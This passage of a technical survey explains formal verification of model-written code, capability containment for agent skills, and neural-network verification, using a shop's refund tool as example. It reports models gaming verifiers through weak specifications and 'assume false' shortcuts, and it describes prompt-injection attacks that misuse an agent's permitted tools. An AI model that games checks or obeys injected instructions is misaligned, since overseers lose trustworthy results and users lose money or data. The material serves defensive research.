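  ensures 0 < amount <= paid - before ==> ok && after == before + amount
  ensures !(0 < amount <= paid - before) ==> !ok && after == before
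{
  var remaining := paid - before;
  if amount <= 0 || amount > remaining {
    return false, before;
  }
  return true, before + amount;
}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the contract from the previous section, one for proper requests and one for improper ones. The arrow `==>` means "implies". Everything between the braces is ordinary code that a model could have written.

Dafny follows each path through the code and derives what must be true for the contract to hold at the end. Write p for `paid`, b for `before` and a for `amount`. On the path that pays, the code has already established that a > 0 and a ≤ p − b. The method returns `true` and the total b + a, which is what the first `ensures` line requires. The second line requires `false` for every improper request, so it holds only if no improper request can reach this point. That gives a verification condition, which has to be true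 for all integers p, b and a:

a > 0 and a ≤ p − b ⟹ 0 < a ≤ p − b.

Dafny checks this condition with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. It gives the solver the negation of the condition, which is that a > 0 and a ≤ p − b, and also that either a ≤ 0 or a > p − b. Each of these alternatives contradicts one of the first two constraints, so the solver returns `unsat`. No such integers exist, so the condition holds for all integers. Dafny then checks a similar condition for the path that rejects the request, which completes the proof.

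Suppose the model had written `amount > paid` instead of `amount > remaining`, so that the check ignored earlier refunds. On the paying path, the solver would look for integers with a > 0, a ≤ p and a > p − b. It would find some, such as p = 3000, b = 2000 and a = 2000, so Dafny would reject the method. The 200 test calls from the first section missed this bug because each used a fresh order, where b = 0.

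*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of gap in mathematical models for planning problems. A language model proposed an extra rule for route planning that excluded triangles through the first city. The rule passed tests on particular maps, but on a map with only three cities it excludes every possible route, because every round trip is a triangle. An attempt at a general proof exposed this rule and four other invalid ones.

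Loops take more work to verify because the solver can't follow a loop whose length it doesn't know. If the shop kept a list of refunds instead of a running total, the method would need a loop to add them up, and someone would have to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every round. Here the invariant would be that the sum so far equals the sum of the first i refunds. Dafny checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it gives the right total when the loop ends. Finding such invariants is a large part of what researchers ask models to do in Dafny.

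The solver can also fail to prove a true condition. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the contract specified every entry of a list, but Dafny didn't prove that two lists with the same entries were equal until an added assertion stated this.

Verus verifies Rust code in roughly the way Dafny verifies code in its own language. In Lean, by contrast, the author writes the proof, with some automation, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas a pass in Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. Lean is therefore closer to proof-carrying code as Necula described it.

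### How often models succeed

Models have quickly become better at proving that code meets its contract. In May, *VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand competition problems in Rust, each with a contract. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, but when given the code and the contract, it proved that the code met the contract for only 13.82%. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 problems in their copy of the benchmark. They translated the contracts and code into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

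Part of the difference comes from the test conditions. Each model had a single attempt in May, while the October agents could submit each proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions, though none needed more than seven. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the original Verus task with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. The model proved only 18 on the first attempt, but 49 within ten. It may have seen the published proofs in training. The report comes from Asymptotic, which built the verifier, so an independent replication would make it more convincing.

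These proofs concern short programs with fixed code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 whole repositories in Lean and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. One small example is a ledger whose contract requires every new account to have a balance of zero. The best agent fully solved 27 repositories, and there were ten that no agent fully solved. Agents failed mostly on properties that span several modules, where they tried to prove each statement separately instead of building up shared lemmas. `issue_refund` alone is about the size of a VeriContest problem, but the shop's whole payment server would be more like one of these repositories.

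Writing the program as well as the proof makes Dafny tasks harder too. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise its work up to 20 times using the verifier's error messages. It was tested on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with their invariants and assertions removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored enough of them to verify 92.7% of the programs, compared with 68.5% in a single attempt. On 250 competition problems where the model also had to write the program, the system produced verified solutions to 56.4%.

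The most widely quoted figures are older and come from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), a set of 12,504 formal specifications. "Vericoding" is the paper's word for generating code and a proof from a specification. The success rates, which cover about 6,900 of the specifications, were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A task counts as solved if any of nine models solved it. The table shows these rates next to those of the best single model and the results from *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same contracts for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages.

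| Language | Vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | Vericoding benchmark, best single model | Same 77 contracts, Gemini-3 Flash | Same 77 contracts, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

The vericoding rates don't show how the languages compare, because the tasks differ. Zhao and colleagues object that success in one language may mean proving that the program stays within an array's bounds, while in another it means proving full correctness. With identical contracts, Dafny is still the easiest, but the gap between Verus and Lean depends on the model. The languages also require different proofs, since Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while in Verus a model must also prove that `paid - before` fits in a machine integer. In the vericoding tests, models usually saw Lean's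 feedback only five times per task. The October result suggests that much of Lean's low score came from this limit and from weaker models.

Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success on DafnyBench had risen from 68% to 96% in just over a year. The 96% again pools results from several models, which is legitimate because a developer can run several and keep whichever proof the verifier accepts. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%.

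### From an accepted proof to a correct component

Suppose Dafny accepts the refund tool. To conclude that the tool is right, the shop needs an argument like this:

1. The checker has accepted a proof that the code meets contract S, given assumptions A.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. Users would be content with any behaviour that S permits.
4. Everything in A is true.
5. Therefore users will be content with whatever the component does.

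The argument is valid, so if the tool misbehaves, at least one premise was false. Checkers can be faulty, but this is a comparatively small concern because many people rely on the same few. New checkers deserve more suspicion. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes Claude agents that wrote verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers. One checker passed both verification and the agent's own checks, although its output stage could print the wrong verdict. Independent checks caught the fault. Even with independent checks, users still had to trust the proof kernels, the compilers, the Verus front end, several parsers and the specifications.

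### Contracts that permit too much

A function that does nothing meets the contract "refunds never exceed the sum paid", or r′(o) ≤ paid(o), provided that earlier refunds were within the limit. The solver would prove this at once, even though the function never issues a refund.

Silva and colleagues define strong and weak contracts for components that always give the same output for the same input. A(x) is the set of outputs, including changes to stored data, that a contract permits for input x. The contract is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input, and weak if it has more than one for some permitted input. If a customer asks for 1,000 cents back on a 3,000-cent order with no earlier refunds, the weak contract permits a new refund total of 0, 1,000 or 3,000, among others. The full contract, r′(o) = r(o) + a, permits only 1,000.

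The tool DafnyCert produces evidence that others can recheck. To show that a contract is weak, it finds a second implementation that also verifies but gives a different result for some input. For example, the contract for a method that counts the rungs to add to a ladder required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a largest permitted step of 1, the original method returned 462, but a version that always returned 0 also verified. To show that a contract is strong, DafnyCert uses Dafny to prove, from the contract alone, that any two permitted outputs for the same input are equal.

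Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts, but a weak contract isn't necessarily faulty. The refund tool may return any unused string as `refund_id`, and prescribing a particular string in the contract would be pointless. A contract that required the tool to refund double the amount would be strong, because it permits exactly one result, but it would still be wrong. The technique shows engineers where a contract leaves a choice open, and they have to decide whether the choice matters.

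A gap in the specification sometimes matters a great deal. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When other researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification. The same omission in a payment server's contract would allow the double refunds that can follow a lost response.

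A specification may be missing altogether. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. On a standard set of coding problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the output, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had shown, for example, that these programs terminate, but not that they compute the right answer. The researchers blame the habit of reporting only the acceptance rate. They don't fault the pipeline, which followed its published prompt.

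They propose a quick check that at least one postcondition refers to a separately written specification. The check can reject a good postcondition written directly in the code, and it can pass a specification that is always true. They therefore also recommend running postconditions on outputs known to be right or wrong, as in the test of the refund contract in the previous section. Every verified program in their pipeline passed the check, but 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

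Weak contracts are more dangerous when a model is trained to satisfy them. Tan used the verifier's approval as the training reward, and the approval rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of the increase came from specification hacking, in which the models exploited weak contracts instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a more credible gain.

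A contract that a model writes from finished code can also copy the code's bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined contracts that incorrect programs satisfied and traced more than half of them to this cause (82% for GPT-5.5). It is safer to settle the contract first, test its strength, and then prevent the model that writes the code from changing it.

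Even a strong contract covers only what it specifies. Breen and colleagues converted their verified easy and medium solutions to Python and ran them against the original competition tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The contracts did not limit running time, and converting the programs to Python made some of them even slower.

### Assumptions inside the proof

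Verification languages let developers postpone parts of a proof while work is in progress. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the verifier treat a statement as true without proving it, and in Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. But `assume false` makes everything after it provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. A refund tool with that line at the start of its code would pass verification whatever it did. Zhao and colleagues found models using such shortcuts to get past the verifier.

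A proof written in good faith can also have gaps that the summary doesn't show. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a linked list in Rust. The final run reported 45 verified items and no errors, but the proof still contained 11 `assume` statements, down from 75. All 11 concerned the connection between the links in memory and the abstract list that the contract describes. An error in one of these assumptions could undermine the result, so anyone who relies on such a proof should ask for the number of assumptions as well as the number of errors.

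The simplest remedy is to search for the shortcuts. Breen and colleagues reject any file that contains `assume` or one of several other bypasses, and check that all the original contract clauses are still there. A second language model then looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the contract so it is always true. Lean offers a firmer test because it can list every axiom a proof depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted only proofs that used Lean's three standard axioms, which also excludes `sorry`, and rechecked each proof in a clean copy. Ye and colleagues copy only the parts that an agent may edit into a fresh version of the repository, so any changes the agent makes to the contract have no effect.

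Contradictions can also come from the contract. An engineer might require an amount to be at least 500, meaning cents, and at most 100, meaning euros. No amount satisfies both conditions, so there are no cases to prove and any code verifies. Silva and colleagues call such a contract vacuous. To detect it, they have Dafny try to prove `false` from the preconditions, and they reject the contract if it succeeds. If Dafny fails, the preconditions may still contain a contradiction that the solver did not find. Running the tool once on an input that meets the preconditions rules this out.

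### Services outside the proof

The Dafny method above computes a new total but moves no money. The real tool has to call a payment provider whose code the shop can't see. In Dafny, a developer can declare the provider's function without a body, give it a contract and mark it `{:extern}`. The verifier then assumes the contract holds without checking it. Breen and colleagues forbid this marker, which is reasonable for competition problems, but a refund tool needs something like it.

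Suppose the shop assumes that if the provider's function reports a failure, no money has moved. The provider then transfers 2,000 cents, but its response is lost, and the function reports a failure. The tool leaves the total unchanged and returns an error, the agent tries again, and the customer receives 4,000 cents. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the assumption about the provider was false.

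Proofs about real systems have gone wrong in this way. Silva and colleagues cite CompCert, a verified C compiler. Its proof relied on a model of the PowerPC processor that omitted the real processor's limit on the size of one instruction field.

A weaker assumption is safer. The shop could declare that the provider's function returns "paid", "refused" or "unknown", and assume nothing about the money in the last case. The verifier would then reject any code that treats "unknown" as a refusal, so the developer or the model would have to write code that asks the provider what happened before paying again. This makes the proof harder, but the verifier now checks that the code handles a likely failure, instead of the shop assuming that the failure won't happen.

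The proof also assumes that `before` doesn't change while the method runs. If two refund requests for 2,000 cents on a 3,000-cent order arrive together, both may read a total of 0 from the shop's database and both may pay out. A database lock that lets only one refund per order run at a time makes the assumption true.

The rest has to be tested, because no proof about the shop's code can establish how someone else's system behaves. Serbanuta and colleagues faced a similar gap because they proved theorems about Lean translations of their Rust programs, not about the programs themselves. They ran both versions on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and found no disagreement. According to Tan, Amazon's cloud division similarly tests the Rust program that customers use for Cedar, its language for access rules, against a specification in Lean. The shop could send small payments through the provider's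 test environment, interrupt some of the responses, and compare the provider's records with its own refund ledger every day.

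## Proving limits on what a component can touch

Writing a full contract takes work, and proving that code meets it takes more. A weaker property needs only a list of what the component may touch. Let E(c) be the set of all effects that component c can cause on any input, and let D be the set of effects that its author declared. The component is contained if

E(c) ⊆ D.

Suppose `issue_refund` declares that its only effect is to add entries to the refund ledger. If it enters 29,990 cents when the agent asked for 2,999, it is contained but incorrect. If it enters the right amount but also sends the customer's address to an analytics company, it meets the contract r′(o) = r(o) + a but isn't contained. Containment limits what a faulty or malicious component can affect, and an engineer can check it without specifying what a correct refund is.

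### What skills declare today

Most skills have no declared set to check. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose opening fields they could parse, only 770 (13%) listed any tools in `allowed-tools`, the one field that resembles a permission list. The field names tools that the agent may use without asking the user. It doesn't restrict anything, and in at least one major agent every other tool stays available. It also can't express access to credentials.

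Of the listings that declared any capabilities, 59% understated what their files could do. Language models inferred the actual capabilities from the files, so the percentage depends on how accurate those inferences were.

### Four levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a signed manifest that lists every capability a skill needs. A capability is a type of effect and its target, such as `fs.read(path)` for reading files or `pay(token, amount)` for transferring money. The manifest also includes one of four verification levels. The level determines when the runtime, the part of the framework that executes calls, needs a person's approval for an irreversible call. A call is irreversible if the runtime can't undo its effects alone, as with a refund.

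| Level | Evidence | Irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person approves each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within the declared set | The runtime approves declared calls automatically |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trial runs with agents that try to cause damage | As above, and the runtime stops the session if its log doesn't match what changed |
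| Formal | A machine-checkable proof of containment | As for "tested" |

Without such levels, a person would have to approve every irreversible call, and Metere expects busy operators to approve them all without reading them. The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it.

The log check compares the operation and target of each change, but not its content. If the log records an approved refund on order A-1042 and the tool pays a hundred times the approved amount on that order, the check still passes. Metere lists this among the failures the check can't catch.

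### Scripts and the model that reads the instructions

In that paper the formal level was only an aspiration. A follow-up, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), proposes a way to reach it by treating a skill's scripts and instructions separately. An analyst can work out the scripts' effects from their text, but not what the model will request after reading the instructions. Metere therefore assumes that the model may request anything at any time, as if an attacker controlled it, and that the runtime can intercept every request. Static analysis covers the scripts, types restrict the model's calls, and a bounded search looks for sequences of calls that the log does not record.

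### Over-estimating what a script can do

Static analysis examines a program without running it. By Rice's theorem, no analysis can compute the exact set of effects E(p) for every program p, so static analysis computes a set Ê(p) that contains E(p). If Ê(p) ⊆ D, then E(p) ⊆ D.

The technique is called abstract interpretation. The analyser works through the program, replacing each value with a summary, such as an interval for a number or a pattern for a file path. For each operation, a rule gives the summary of the result. If the analyser reaches something it can't summarize, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, it records "any effect" and the skill fails the check.

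Suppose the shop's refund skill contains this script, and its manifest permits writing only in the folder `receipts/`:

```python
def save_receipt(order_id, text):
    path = "receipts/" + order_id + ".txt"
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(text)
```

The script receives `order_id` only at run time, so the analysis summarizes it as "any string". It then summarizes `path` as `receipts/`, any string, and `.txt`, in that order. This pattern includes `receipts/../orders/A-1042.txt`, where the two dots lead out of the folder and into the order records. Ê(p) therefore extends beyond D, and the analysis rejects the script.

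If all the shop's order numbers consist of a letter, a hyphen and digits, the script never writes outside `receipts/`, but nothing in the code enforces that format. The author can add a line that stops the script unless `order_id` matches it. An analyser that takes such checks into account then narrows the pattern and accepts the script. The check also protects the shop if a customer's text ever ends up in `order_id`.

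A coarser analysis would accept the original script. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a system that distinguishes only eight types of resource and four levels of access (none, read, write and admin). If the skill declares write access to the file system, SkillFortify accepts the receipt script, but it also accepts a script that overwrites the order records.

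SkillFortify infers a skill's effects from patterns in its text, for instance network access from a web address. Bhardwaj proves that a skill which passes can't exceed its declared access, but the proof applies only to behaviour that the patterns cover. The patterns may miss a command that a script assembles while running. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify flagged no benign skills. Its reported F1 score of 96.15% implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones.

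### Rejecting undeclared calls with types

For the model's calls, Metere uses a refinement type, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached. Every call has to pass through one function:

dispatch : { e : Call | cap(e) ∈ D } → Result

Here cap(e) is the capability that call e requires. The compiler rejects any runtime code that passes a call to `dispatch` without first establishing the condition. If the refund skill declares only the capabilities to read orders and write receipts, a malicious message may cause the model to request a payment, but the request never reaches the payment service.

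Calls from a model need both a type and a run-time check. The compiler runs before the model has produced any calls, so only a run-time check can inspect each call and establish the condition that the type requires. The type ensures that programmers don't omit this check on some path or remove it later. Metere's recommendation to keep only one of the two, on the grounds that one duplicates the other, is therefore poor advice for these calls.

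### Searching sequences of calls

Bounded model checking checks every possible run of up to K steps for a violation. In Metere's method, a violation is a change in the world without a matching approved call in the log.

Suppose a skill may make payments and write receipts. Each call is then a payment, a write or something undeclared, so there are nine possible sequences of two calls. If the runtime mistakenly merged identical log entries, no single call would reveal the fault, but two identical payments in a row would, because they would produce two transfers and one log entry. The search finds this fault at K = 2, provided its model of the runtime contains the same mistake.

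With |D| declared capabilities, there are (|D| + 1)ᴷ possible sequences of K calls. Metere considers it practical to try them all for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million sequences. For longer runs, the paper uses an SMT solver, the type of program that Dafny relies on, and sets K to about 100. The runtime already compares its log with the world about every 100 calls.

### What the composition theorem establishes

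Metere's composition theorem states that the skill is contained in every session if all three checks succeed and the runtime keeps comparing its log with the world. As written, the theorem doesn't follow from the paper's definition of containment.

Metere defines the trace of a session as every call the model requests, explicitly including those the runtime denies, and every effect the scripts cause. A skill is contained if every capability in the trace belongs to the declared set D. But the model may request anything. If it requests an undeclared payment and the runtime refuses, `pay` is still in the trace, so containment has failed even though no money moved. The types prove only that undeclared requests never take effect.

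Elsewhere the paper describes the types as a filter between the model and the services it calls:

π(y) = cap(y) if cap(y) ∈ D, and ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means that there is no admissible call. Metere argues that this filter eliminates undeclared calls before the runtime even considers whether to approve them. If the trace began after the filter, it would contain no undeclared requests and the theorem would hold. But the paper's trace begins before it, and the log has a record for every request. A simpler repair is to define containment over executed effects only. The static analysis then proves it for the scripts, and the types prove it for the model's calls.

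The bounded search tests whether the log is complete, so it does not help prove that effects stay within D. In sessions with more than K calls, the runtime's own comparison finds a missing entry only after the change has happened, too late to stop a payment.

The definition also omits each capability's target and keeps only its name. If the definition is read literally, a skill that may write to `receipts/` would count as contained even if it wrote to the order records, since both are file writes. The static analysis does compare paths, and the check on the model's calls would have to compare them too.

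Even with these repairs, the theorem assumes that the runtime is correct and that no code bypasses `dispatch`. Metere also lists three remaining problems. The model can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, which requires no capability. Someone else can change the state of the world between a call's approval and its execution. An attacker can also pressure a person into approving a harmful call.

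The evidence so far is thin, since the paper is a single-author preprint that demonstrates the method on one sample skill, which fetches web pages and summarizes them. The static analysis found that the skill's script also wrote to a cache folder that the manifest only allowed it to read. After the manifest was corrected, the skill passed all three checks. As with proof-carrying code, a skill that passes comes with its evidence, and the runtime repeats the checks before loading it.

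The published software is simpler than the method in the paper. It searches the scripts for text patterns, which over-estimate the effects only if every way of causing an effect has a pattern. It also tries sequences one by one instead of using a solver. The sample skill has three capabilities after the correction, so a limit of 100 calls would mean trying 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences. Metere reports that all 53 unit tests pass, but gives no error rate on a collection of real skills.

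### Checking code that an agent has just written

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that checks each program an agent writes immediately before it runs. The model writes in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. The developer specifies the type the program must have. If the program doesn't match, the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again. A program of type `Int`, for example, can compute a whole number but can't touch a file or the network.

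The shop could define a type `RefundIO` with only two operations, reading an order and adding a ledger entry. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different type, so the compiler would reject a program that used it. If the program starts another agent to do part of the work, that agent has the same limits or stricter ones.

For files, ELBA uses values of type `Path`, each of which grants access to one folder and its contents. A program can't create a `Path` from plain text, only narrow one it already has. If `receipts` is such a value, the receipt script would write to

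```haskell
receipts // (orderId ++ ".txt")
```

This passes the type check without testing the order number's format. At runtime, the `//` operator works out where the path leads and rejects any result outside the folder. ELBA therefore accepts the harmless script that static analysis rejects, but a bad path now makes the script fail while it runs, possibly after the customer has received the refund.

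Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's types enforce for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each call to an agent with ordinary code that queries a model, type-checks the answer and runs it. It treats the model as an arbitrary function, so the result holds whatever the model returns. The proof requires a sound type system, so ELBA uses a restricted form of Haskell without the usual loopholes. The whole application, including the code around the agent, must also be in that language. If the shop's own ledger operation wrote to the wrong table, every program of type `RefundIO` could do so too.

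The evaluation used a simulated Slack workspace in which some messages contain an attacker's instructions. All four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack even without a policy, so Zhou and colleagues forced the injections to take effect by replacing a sub-agent's task with the injected instruction whenever the sub-agent read one. With policies on, ELBA blocked the attack in all 735 runs for each model, compared with 425 to 621 without them.

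But the policies also blocked legitimate work. Agents completed 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks with them and 494 to 558 without them. The policies restrict where information may flow, and a Haskell library enforces them partly while the program runs, so the results don't isolate the effect of type checking. In a second experiment, agents compiled bibliographies, and the types allowed only entries from a trusted database. Zhou and colleagues found no false citations among the 925 these agents produced, compared with 19 among 1,002 from an ordinary agent. They report no measurements for the file restrictions, the case closest to containment.

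Results from a similar system suggest that writing typed code is not in itself a handicap. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write Scala, with types that record which capabilities each piece of code can use. On simulated retail customer service tasks, three models scored 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repair tasks, the one model tested scored 1.7 points lower. ELBA's larger losses came from its strict policies. The shop would have to weigh those losses against the attacks the policies stop.

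### Harm within the permitted limits

One objection to containment is that it proves too little, because a component can do harm using only the effects it declared. For example, a refund tool must be able to make payments, so it can also refund too much. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a demonstration attack on an agent that had permission to read its conversation history and send Slack messages. An injected instruction specified the recipient, and the two permissions did not establish that the user had authorized sending the information there.

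A declared set can also be so wide that almost any program would be contained in it, and containment then means almost nothing. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found 94 skills that requested permissions far beyond their function. Its example is an invented skill that fixes style errors in code but may read and write every file and contact any host.

Containment can't replace a contract, as the objection says, but a narrow declared set still limits the damage. If the shop limits each payment to 5,000 cents and permits payments only to the customer's original payment method, one call can't lose more than €50, whatever the model does. A limit of 20 refunds a day would cap the daily loss at €1,000, though enforcing it requires a monitor that follows the running agent. The agent could still refund a wrong amount below €50, which only the contract rules out.

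Restrictions on data have to cover what happens between two permitted actions, such as transforming a secret and using the network. Odersky and colleagues wrap secret data so that the agent's code can transform it but can't print it or send it anywhere, even if the agent may use the network for other purposes. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secrets leaked. Without the wrapping, secrets leaked in 2 trials with one model and 11 with the other. Their guarantee doesn't cover wrong results, leaks through timing, or the behaviour of outside programs that the agent starts.

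The right set also depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) looked for skills that do more than the user's current task requires. Code analysis identified 1,891 candidates, and test runs confirmed 1,498. When a customer only asks whether a refund has gone through, the agent doesn't need `pay`, so the framework can withhold it until a task requires it.

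## What can be guaranteed about learned components

Suppose the shop wants to catch dishonest claims before the agent calls `issue_refund`. It trains a classifier on past requests and adds it to the framework as `fraud_score`, which takes a request and returns a number between 0 and 1. A contract would need a postcondition such as "the score is above 0.5 exactly when the customer is lying". Nobody can write that as a formula over the input, because the input is only a message, a photograph and an order history, and none of these proves whether the lamp arrived broken.

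Even when the input determines the answer, there is usually no formula for computing it. Whether a photograph shows a crack depends only on its pixels, but no engineer can list the pixel values that make a crack, so people train models for such tasks. The shop collects requests with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until it reproduces most of those answers. The examples specify the right answers only for the requests in the collection.

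### Properties that fit in a formula

An engineer can still write down some properties a good fraud classifier should have. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for a request x, where x is a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ.

- Output range: 0 ≤ s(x) ≤ 1 for every x.
- Monotonicity: if x′ differs from x only in having more earlier disputes, then s(x) ≤ s(x′).
- Stability around a request x, usually called robustness: every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i gets a score on the same side of 0.5 as x.

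Engineers at Collins Aerospace specified properties of all three kinds for a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes this network among its test cases. The stability properties allow up to 16 readings to change by between 5% and 40%.

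A classifier that returns 0.1 for every request has all three properties but never detects fraud. These properties are weak contracts, like "refunds never exceed the sum paid", because they leave out the task itself. Proving that a network's answers are stable also doesn't show that they are correct. In the same competition, verifiers proved many stability properties of two image classifiers that label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

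### Proving a property for a whole region

Neural-network verification takes a network N, a region X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs, and tries to prove that

N(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

This is a contract with precondition x ∈ X and postcondition N(x) ∈ Y. As with Dafny, the verifier looks for a counterexample. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

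h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU, the function max(0, ·), is a common building block of neural networks. We want to prove that y ≤ 1. This is true because y is the distance between the two inputs, but a verifier has to derive the bound from the weights.

The simplest method computes an interval for each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. In fact, y cannot reach 2, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same difference.

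Splitting the region into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 holds throughout the region. Cutting each input's range in half also works, because plain intervals prove y ≤ 1 on each of the four smaller squares.

A third method bounds y without splitting into cases, using d = x₁ − x₂. For d between −1 and 1, (1 + d)/2 is at least max(0, d), so h₁ ≤ (1 + d)/2. Similarly, h₂ ≤ (1 − d)/2. Adding these bounds cancels d and gives y ≤ 1.

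Verifiers can also use a zonotope to track how values depend on each other. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a set of fixed directions, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. If x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the zonotope for the pair (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), whereas intervals would include the whole square around it.

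In larger networks, the errors of the straight-line bounds add up from layer to layer. The best current tools therefore compute these bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds fail. If the signs of n ReLU units remain undecided, there may be 2ⁿ cases to consider. A general shortcut is unlikely, because one benchmark in the competition translates 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does.

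### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which verifiers attempt the same problems on hardware of equal cost. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each by a proof or a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of these problems, from the smallest networks to the largest.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
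|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | All points near a sentence get the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Stability, monotonicity, output range | 62 of 62 |
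| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Stability when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Stability | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Stability when between one and all pixels change | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are tiny compared with VGG-16, but the tool settled only 62% of their problems, partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed these problems, had left out the ones that a simpler method could easily prove. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. One other tool, ACT, answered "proved" for all 200 transformer problems. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that always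 gave that answer would have had the same score.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the previous contest, which eight teams entered and α,β-CROWN also won. VGG-16 was already among its networks, so the upper limit on size did not rise in 2026. The problems did become more varied. The new version of the contest's specification language can directly express properties that compare two runs of one network, such as monotonicity, which the old version could not.

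Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained this way. One network classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66% would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. For another network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

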